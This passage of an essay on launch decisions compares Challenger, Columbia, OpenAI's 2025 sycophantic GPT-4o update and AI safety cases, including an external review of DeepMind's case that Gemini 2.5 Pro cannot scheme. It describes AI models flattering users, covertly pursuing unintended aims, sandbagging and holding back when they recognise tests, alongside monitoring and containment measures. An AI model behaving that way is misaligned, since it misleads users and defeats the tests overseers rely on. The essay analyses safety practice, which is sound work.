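The engineers also could not have proved that the launch was dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the fatal flight. A prediction that the cold would make every joint fail would therefore have been wrong for most of them.

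Mulloy told the Commission that others' accounts of the evening were "at best" potentially misleading. He denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy testified that hard questions were normal in such discussions. NASA's launch criteria did not cover the temperature of the joints, and Thiokol wanted to add one that did, so Mulloy reasoned that he was not reversing anything. Each side could therefore see its own position as the default, the engineers because they wanted to stay within the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown, and Mulloy because he wanted to apply the existing rules.

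The dispute over 53°F may also have drawn attention away from milder options. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood why NASA might challenge that figure, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature for which the boosters had qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant. A 40°F limit on the joints would have restricted launches much less than a 53°F limit and would still have stopped this one, but Thiokol's final recommendation contained no temperature limit.

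### What the senior managers heard

Just before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas would delay the ships sent to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, that his level had resolved it, and that no launch rule had been broken.

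| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly | Thiokol engineer | The evidence, and that he and Thompson still opposed the launch |
| Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy | Managers at Marshall | The evidence, the first recommendation and the reversal, but not what happened in Thiokol's private discussion |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | That some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, and that the company had since recommended a launch in writing |
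| Aldrich | Manager of the shuttle programme | The problems with sea conditions and ice, but nothing about Thiokol's objections |
| Jesse Moore | NASA's associate administrator for space flight | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

Lucas testified that Reinartz had described Thiokol and Marshall as unanimous. Once one of the four managers had signed a written recommendation for the company, it was accurate to report that "Thiokol" recommended launching, but this hid that its engineers did not. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many of them were opposed. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Those decision-makers were testifying after a disaster and had every reason to agree, but it is well established that they did not know all the facts.

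Launch reviews had been losing detail about O-ring erosion since long before that night. When Aldrich checked the papers for earlier reviews, he found that one from 1984 had given figures for the erosion. A review in early 1985 referred back to those figures. Later ones noted only that there had been another instance and that it was not a concern. The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies. After serious damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy then waived six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

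### Did the managers know they were taking a gamble?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Many people see the episode as a simple story of managers who knew the danger and launched anyway.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers had together come to accept O-ring damage over several years. Each time they found damage, they explained it and then treated it as expected. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules on the evening before the launch and did not think they were taking an unusual risk.

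Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) wrote for a different purpose, but the details they give fit this account. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, one ring eroded by 0.053 inches. The engineers blamed a defect in the putty, and that figure became the limit of their "experience base", the range of damage from which the shuttle had returned safely. They later raised the pressure used to test the seals for leaks, expecting this to cause more erosion but judging the risk tolerable. In 1985 the inner ring of a joint at the nozzle burned through. The engineers concluded that something as small as a hair or a piece of lint had probably kept it from sealing. By January 1986, erosion at three joints on one flight was "within the experience base". Each explanation was plausible at the time, but the range of damage that caused no alarm had become much wider.

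Other evidence supports the harsher account. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice president in writing that a failure in one of these joints could kill the crew. NASA received a full briefing on the seals on 19 August and chose to keep flying during the redesign, because grounding the shuttle would have delayed flights by about two years. The people who made that decision knew there was a problem but not what caused it.

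Normalisation best explains why, on the last evening, nobody discussed grounding the shuttle until the fault was fixed. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until then. They had lost that argument in August and felt unable to make it again, so they argued only about the cold. Normalisation explains the reversal less well, because the engineers had not come to accept cold launches as normal and told NASA so directly. But the managers could have knowingly overridden them only if they believed the seals might well fail, and Hardy testified that he checked his view of the data with several advisers during the break and that none of them disagreed. The managers probably heard the warning but discounted it, largely because damaged rings had always held before.

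### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of information, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he pointed out that their 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 previous flights, and that none plotted damage against temperature. The charts also left out flights without damage, which are needed to judge the effect of cold. Tufte drew a graph that showed damage rising as the temperature fell, with the forecast for Challenger far colder than any previous flight. He argued that with that graph, "no one would have dared" to launch.

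Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph. Boisjoly had asked in September 1985 for the temperatures of past launches, along with other data, and had received none of it. The graph also mixed air temperatures with the temperatures of the rings inside the boosters, which can differ. In January 1985, the air was at 64°F when the rings were at an estimated 53°F.

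They also argued that he had measured the wrong thing. His graph gave each flight a single damage score, but the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past a ring that had failed to seal. On the 53°F flight, the blackened grease covered an arc of 80 degrees on one joint and 110 degrees on another. On the 75°F flight, the grease was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. Boisjoly tried to make this comparison with his photographs, but the managers took the warm flight as proof that temperature was not the cause.

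The engineers' other evidence was mixed. Thompson had squeezed a ring between two plates and then pulled the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes, though the seal has to work within a fraction of a second. But four boosters that were fired on the ground with their rings at 47°F to 50°F had sealed properly.

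Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and the paper concedes the presentation could have been better. Still, the point about missing data is hard to rebut. Tufte is right that flights without damage belonged in the analysis, and a good graph might have given Boisjoly an answer when someone asked him for numbers. Tufte's certainty about the result is much less convincing. Even the complete graph would have stopped at 53°F, so managers who wanted proof of failure could still have objected that nobody knew what happened at 26°F.

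### Columbia's debris slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch and struck its left wing. During the 16-day mission, engineers on the ground tried to assess the damage. They had no pictures of the wing, so they relied partly on a computer model called Crater. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

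The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined a slide that the engineers had used to brief managers on Crater's results, and published a critique of the slide by Tufte. The slide contained the most important caveat, but in a form that was easy to miss.

| Words on the slide | What they meant |
|---|---|
| Title: "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism" | The model had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces of foam |
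| "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | A piece of foam that was heavy and fast enough could break through the shuttle's protective tiles |
| Bottom line: "1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam that hit Columbia was about 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the model might be no guide at all |

The slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, to mean anything from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill the crew. Tufte suggested that an accurate title would have called the models irrelevant. Later analysis put the difference in size at 400 times, which still gives little support to the original title.

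The CAIB concluded that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It found that explanations and supporting details are lost as information passes from analysts to middle managers and then to leaders. In this case, the engineers' conclusion reached leaders without the reason to doubt it. A manager who reads "conservatism" assumes that the true damage is probably smaller than the estimate, and so has less reason to ask what else the engineers can do to find out than one who reads "640 times larger".

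When NASA released the slides, it said they were only part of an analysis that had also included "extensive verbal communication", according to the news site Spaceflight Now. That is a fair point about people who attended the briefings, but the slides also circulated by email, without the conversation. A clearer version of this slide would still have been about the tiles, while the fatal hole was in the carbon panels on the wing's front edge. Its main benefit would have been to show managers how little anyone knew.

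NASA managers had stopped being alarmed by foam strikes, much as they had with O-ring erosion. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster on another flight. According to the CAIB, staff first recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly. The programme instead recorded it as an "action", due after the next launch. At the review for that launch, managers accepted that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue, and at Columbia's review nobody brought it up. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, reread the earlier reasoning during the flight and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the review where managers accepted that reasoning and had not questioned it.

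The deadline in this case was more than a year away. NASA's leaders wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and delays had used up all the slack in the schedule. By December 2002, programme managers expected to be one to two months late. Their slide for NASA's administrator gave the most probable launch date as 19 March to 19 April, but ended with "Program Target Remains 2/19/04". Ham was also responsible for preparing the next shuttle flight, and the CAIB found that most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. It judged that the target date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strike.

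### The missing photographs

The engineers could have learned more from military cameras that could photograph the shuttle in orbit. According to a NASA (2013) case study, Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch images, asked Wayne Hale, a senior manager, to look into getting these photographs, and Hale agreed. Spaceflight Now reported that the CAIB counted this as the first of three separate requests for images, and found at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

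None of the requests produced a picture. According to The New York Times (2003), Ham told reporters that she had heard someone wanted images and had spent much of 22 January trying unsuccessfully to find out who. The CAIB blamed the programme's managers for denying the engineers' request. Ham's account does not really conflict with this, because managers can easily turn down a request that reaches them without the names of the people who made it or their reasons.

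Managers would not obtain the images until the engineers showed that the shuttle was in danger, but the engineers needed the images to show that. The CAIB wrote that a good safety culture requires people to prove an operation safe, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". The reversed burden had affected how managers judged the evidence at the Challenger teleconference, and with Columbia it also kept engineers from getting the evidence. According to Furniss, an aviation journalist, CAIB chairman Harold Gehman told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

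### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one of its own mistakes in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

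The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its review. Automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests measured sycophancy.

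OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" despite the favourable results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user data over the testers.

OpenAI's wording puts the burden of proof on the testers, because "only" and "subjective" make their evidence sound too weak to justify holding back. It also presents just two options, launching or withholding, although OpenAI might have asked the testers to spend another few days finding out what felt wrong. The wording comes from the company's later account, and the people who made the choice may have discussed it differently.

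The user data were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result, and a model may do well on such a test because it flatters people.

Suppose that one in five updates has a serious problem of this kind, and that users like 90% of good updates and 90% of flattering ones. An update with a favourable A/B test then still has a 20% chance of having the problem. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 43% chance of having it. These figures are invented, but they show how testers' unease can be better evidence of a problem than a precise measurement of whether users like an update.

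The real figures could be less favourable to the testers. OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they objected to nearly everything, ignoring them would have been more reasonable. The account of their warning also comes from OpenAI itself, although the company had little to gain from inventing a warning that it then ignored.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it has only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. These commitments address the cause directly, because they let people stop a launch without quantitative proof of a problem. OpenAI's published rules for severe risks would not have caught the sycophancy, which is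 outside the three kinds of ability they cover.

### Reports of shortened testing

OpenAI did not mention a deadline in its account of the update. Journalists have reported deadline pressure before other launches, relying mostly on unnamed sources. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

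In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Automation can plausibly shorten safety testing without weakening it, since many tests that once needed weeks of human work can now run overnight, and testing should be judged by how many dangerous abilities it would find rather than how long it takes. But automated tests mostly cover problems their designers have already thought of. Experts need time to find new ones, and only people had noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update.

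The harm from a short test also depends on whether a company requires proof of danger or proof of safety. When a few days of tests could not settle whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI treated the model as dangerous. A company that required proof of danger could have taken the same inconclusive results as a reason to proceed.

OpenAI has since become more willing to miss its own dates, as its training pauses and its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 show. It is harder to tell whether testers now have enough time, because developers do not consistently publish how long each test lasted or when the tester received the final model.

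### Four ways to lose a warning

The cases differ enough to separate four mechanisms that people often run together under the name of launch pressure.

| | Challenger | Columbia | GPT-4o update of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Launch the next morning | A space station launch more than a year away | None reported |
| Reversed burden of proof | Yes, according to the engineers; NASA's managers disagreed | Yes, in the CAIB's judgement | In effect, since the testers' doubts had to outweigh good results |
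| Doubts lost in condensing | Yes, at several levels | Yes, on the slide and between flights | Unknown |
| Numbers preferred to judgement | Yes, when Boisjoly could not quantify his concern | Partly, since the engineers relied on a model far outside its tested range | Yes |

A deadline can make each of the other problems worse. It leaves less time to collect data, shortens summaries and makes waiting seem like the option that needs justifying. But OpenAI's update suggests that a warning can be overruled without a deadline, and Columbia's engineers had more than two weeks before re-entry. A later launch date would not have helped if managers had still asked for proof of danger, or if the company had spent the extra time repeating a test that measured the wrong thing.

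The preference for numbers is also partly reasonable, because hunches are often wrong and a company that stopped for every one would release very little. But it is a mistake to treat an unmeasured concern as if it had been shown to be small.

All of these cases became public because something went wrong, which makes it hard to judge how much weight a warning deserves. Investigators who search the records after an accident nearly always find that somebody was worried, but they do not search the records of successful launches in the same way. After NASA heard the full briefing on the O-rings in August 1985, it launched five shuttles before Challenger, and all five came back. Near misses such as the corrosion found at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in 2002 help a little, but inquiries into them are rarer.

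Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 launches and engineers object to 300 of them. Ten launches end in an accident, and engineers had objected to nine of those ten. An investigator who studied only the accidents would find that managers had ignored a warning before 90% of them. But only 3% of the launches that went ahead over an objection ended in an accident, and many of the managers who overruled the engineers would have taken their luck as evidence that the engineers worried too much.

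Ignoring the objections would have been wrong, because in this example an objection meant an accident was about 21 times as likely. Whether an objection should have stopped the launch depends on how harmful an accident would be compared with an unnecessary delay. Heeding every objection would mean about 33 delays for each accident prevented. That is well worth it if an accident kills seven people and a delay lasts a day, but not if the worst outcome is a chatbot that flatters its users for a weekend. No AI company has published the figures needed to calculate its own ratio, including how many launches went well despite a warning.

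## Do safety cases inform decision-makers or mainly persuade them?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas at the Challenger teleconference the engineers ended up having to show that the launch was dangerous. Because a safety case sets out the steps between the test results and the conclusion, a reader can see where the argument is weak. However, its writers usually want the project to go ahead, and a long, orderly document can make a poor argument look rigorous.

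Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain extended them to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and they later spread to healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases for frontier AI one of its research topics.

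### A small case for one release

In this invented example, a company wants to give 200 vetted customers a new model that is good at finding weaknesses in software.

The writers start with a top claim that is specific enough to test, which "the model is safe" is not. For example, they might claim that during a three-month trial with these customers, with filters and monitoring switched on, there is less than a 0.1% chance that the model will enable a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. They then break the top claim into sub-claims and look for evidence for each one. They also record their assumptions and list defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate or weaken a step in the argument if correct.

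| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted customers can use the model | Investigators sent 50 false applications, and staff rejected them all | Customers protect their accounts | An attacker buys a stolen login |
| The filters stop the model from giving serious help with an attack | Outside testers made 1,000 attempts; 20 got forbidden help, but none got a working attack | Attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers | A new method gets past the filters nearly every time |
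| Monitoring catches misuse in time to stop it | Staff found 48 of 50 staged attempts within an hour | Real misuse resembles the staged attempts | An attacker splits the work into harmless-looking requests |
| Nobody can steal the model | A security firm spent four weeks trying to break in and failed | Attackers have no help from inside | An employee copies the weights |
| The model cannot carry out a major attack without expert help | It failed in 12 simulated attacks | It tried its best in the tests | It recognised the tests and held back |

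The writers also have to explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim, and why the five sub-claims together are enough. Finding staged attempts within an hour helps only if a real attack takes much longer. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for an AI cyber safety case because it places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

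Each defeater then needs an answer. The company could require two people to approve any copy of the weights, which would make theft by an employee harder. If it finds no reliable way to detect an attacker who splits up the work, it has to change the release, gather more evidence, or record the doubt as a residual risk that a named person accepts.

People who did not write the case should then review it for defeaters that the writers missed. Finally, someone summarises it for the decision-maker. A summary such as "the safety case supports the release" would leave out most of what the exercise produced. It would be more useful to tell the board that the company is least sure of its monitoring, which missed two of 50 staged attempts, and that nobody has tested it against split requests.

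### Five strong claims, one weaker conclusion

Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims and the argument needs all of them. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 20 such claims, it would be about 36%. To be 95% confident that all five hold, the company would need to be about 99% confident in each.

Claims in a real safety case are rarely independent, because one mistake can undermine several of them. The table keeps each claim at 95% and changes only how the doubts overlap.

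| How the doubts overlap | Chance that all five claims hold |
|---|---|
| No two claims ever fail together | 75% |
| The claims are independent | 77% |
| There is a 3% chance of one flaw that breaks all five, such as carelessness in the team that gathered the evidence | 87% |
| The claims all hold or all fail together | 95% |

Overlapping doubts make an argument stronger when it needs every claim to be true, but weaker when it relies on one safeguard to back up another. For example, filters and monitoring might each have a 5% chance of failing, with either one enough to stop an attack. If the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 400. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together in one case in 20. A manager who wants a release could make a case look stronger by assuming that doubts overlap in the first kind of argument and that failures are independent in the second, so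 a reviewer should ask for the reasons behind both assumptions.

The 77% is also not the chance that the release is safe. If one sub-claim fails, the argument no longer proves the top claim, but the top claim may still be true. For example, an employee might be able to steal the model but never do so.

### What the supporters expect

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers could use safety cases for their own decisions and that governments could require them. A regulator that writes fixed tests for a fast-changing technology will soon be testing for the wrong things. With a safety case, the regulator instead states how safe a system must be, and the developer, who knows the system best, must explain how it meets that standard. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) adds that writing and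 reviewing safety cases would help companies keep many of the promises they made at the AI Seoul Summit.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also describes four reasons a safety case can give for thinking a model is safe: the model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, its developer may be able to control it, it may be trustworthy, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it. Arguments from inability are the simplest but stop working as models improve. If the reason is written down, a board can notice when it no longer applies, which is hard to do with a table of test scores.

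### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe.

BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find dangers such as the one that had been in the aircraft's design for decades. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

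He also found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. The Nimrod safety case had a top claim, a list of hazards and an independent adviser, but the people responsible for the aircraft learned less from it than they would have from a note saying that most of the hazards remained unresolved.

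Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to turn attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues later used the same name for a different document, one that argues a system is dangerous and that a decision-maker would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This objection is a reason for caution about the name and the history, but it does not rule out that a board would benefit from a written argument for the other side.

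### Confirmation bias and the evidence on outcomes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias, and even honest people are subject to it. She wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

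Leveson also found hardly any careful evaluation of whether safety cases work. Their effect is difficult to study because industries tend to adopt them after a disaster, while changing many other things too. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents would not show which change had caused it. No randomized trial has compared oil platforms with and without safety cases. The long use of safety cases in dangerous industries shows that engineers and regulators find them workable, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents.

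One way to address the problem Leveson identified is to build the search for doubts into the method. Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires writers and reviewers to look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. BAE's engineers had also listed hazards, so requiring a search does not ensure a thorough one. The approach could correct some of the bias, but only if the people searching have the time, knowledge and incentive to find real problems.

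Feakins and colleagues give a different reply, that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts what remains. The case then explains those decisions. Much of the AI literature instead describes an argument that a developer writes after training, to show that tests of the finished model found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe mainly because of how engineers designed them, and that bird-strike tests are one step among many.

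Some writers warn that a safety case written only at the end of development can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organisation already wants to do. This fits the Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case came three decades after the aircraft itself. Timing also matters for boards. When a finished AI model reaches the directors, its training is already paid for, customers may be waiting, and the only remaining ways to reduce the risk are filters, monitoring and delay. A safety case begun earlier could let the directors question the training data or the design.

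Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers do not carry over the techniques of older industries, the record of those industries gives no reason to use safety cases for AI. That is right, but the record mostly shows that safety cases have long been used. They also concede that some of the techniques, such as mathematical proofs about software, will probably not work for large neural networks, which creates some tension in their reply.

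### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

The most detailed public test of an AI safety case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind model. In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues published an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues published their findings from reviewing that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

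DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of itself and its surroundings. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, based on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. DeepMind therefore does not have to show that the model lacks any inclination to scheme, which would be much harder.

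Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top claim before they started and to let the company comment on their draft. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other, and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and for being unusually open about some of its weak points.

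The reviewers first had difficulty because the case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers answered that, without a social consensus, DeepMind had to say what scale of harm its case covered. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. An AI-caused disaster that killed 500 people would refute DeepMind's claim under the reviewers' definition, but not under the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A director who read only the top claim could not tell what scale of harm the case had ruled out.

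The setting was also unclear. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Search. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that staff might connect to it.

The reviewers then disputed the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four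 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone having to hide anything.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a scheming model would have to pursue its aims deliberately, perhaps repeatedly, without anyone noticing. But such a model could cause an outage by submitting one bad update that looked like a mistake. The CrowdStrike outage was severe by the reviewers' threshold, so it contradicts DeepMind's premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found that it amounted to little more than a short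 paragraph and an intuitive comparison with employees.

The test results supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind drew. The reviewers judged them moderate evidence that the model does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use. The safety case also did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

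Sandbagging matters especially here because it could affect both sets of tests. Suppose a director is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. DeepMind needs only one of these to be true, so if the two judgements are independent, the director can be 96% confident in the second part of the argument. If a single flaw such as sandbagging would make both judgements wrong, that confidence falls to 80%. The first part must also hold, so a director who is 90% confident in it ends up about 86% or 72% confident in the whole argument. These percentages are invented, and Barrett and colleagues published none of their own in their main findings.

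DeepMind had itself named some defeaters (reasons the case might fail) and still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The case also relied on the models lacking certain abilities, some of which the company was working to improve. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would invalidate the case.

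### Did the case inform a decision?

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5. The model's official documentation cites the case, but a later version of DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests the case may have been research. Barrett and colleagues listed 14 purposes DeepMind might have had, including supporting a deployment decision, creating a template for others, pre-empting criticism and heading off regulation.

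This uncertainty affects how harshly to judge the case. The reviewers held it to the standard for a decision about a dangerous system, which is too strict if DeepMind meant only to propose a method. They acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. But citing an argument in a released product's documentation lends the product some of the argument's authority, whatever the argument's original purpose.

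The review has limits, and it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, helped create the method the reviewers applied, and some members of the team had never worked on a safety case before. Without DeepMind's internal documents, the reviewers could not know whether the company had answered some of their objections in private. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports.

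During the first reading, the team members had between them already noticed many of the concerns they later developed at length. The reviewers write that, with quicker access to DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. This is encouraging for a board with little time, because a few experienced readers working separately for some days could probably find that a central term has no definition or that nobody has stated which decision the case supports. They would be less likely to find subtler faults, such as cited papers that support only a weaker claim.

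### Telling executives how sure to be

The top claim of a safety case is usually a yes-or-no statement, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk". The evidence rarely justifies a plain yes, so executives need to know how confident the writers are. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify, but the attempt improved the case.

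Barrett, Fox and colleagues also proposed a way to make the estimates easier to repeat. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The team replaced the experts with language models, so anyone can rerun the process and inspect the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and language models that learned from similar data may make the same errors.

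Other researchers doubt that the numbers are reliable. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that existing methods could produce implausible results, and found little evidence that any were trustworthy in practice. In the review of DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues reported their judgements in words such as "moderate" and "weak", explaining that the underlying probabilities were highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own understanding, but they did not find its output useful.

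Describing confidence in words has drawbacks too, because a director may take "moderate" to mean anything from 50% to 90%. Without a number, directors also can't work out how much doubt about the argument adds to the risk. In the invented release, the company claims that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 0.1%. Suppose it is 77% confident in that claim and thinks the chance could be 2% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about 0.5%, roughly five times the claimed limit, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

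The calculation is rough, since the 2% is a guess, but it draws attention to how bad things could be if the case is mistaken, which a yes-or-no claim leaves out. Executives could learn most of what they need from a stated range for the risk, the weakest step in the argument, and the likely consequences if that step fails. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask the developer which parts it considers weakest, ideally after forming their own view.

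### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce safety cases, which are structured safety documents, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This partly answers the objection that AI safety cases come too late, but it is still narrower than the practice in older industries. The guidelines do not cover employees' use of a model or its release to the public, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

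A safety case under these guidelines would cover alignment training to make the model less likely to misbehave, containment to keep it inside its test environment, and monitoring to detect misbehaviour quickly. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. The reviewers found this kind of evidence missing from DeepMind's case.

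The most relevant proposals for decision-makers concern who checks the case. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarised them as follows:

- Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
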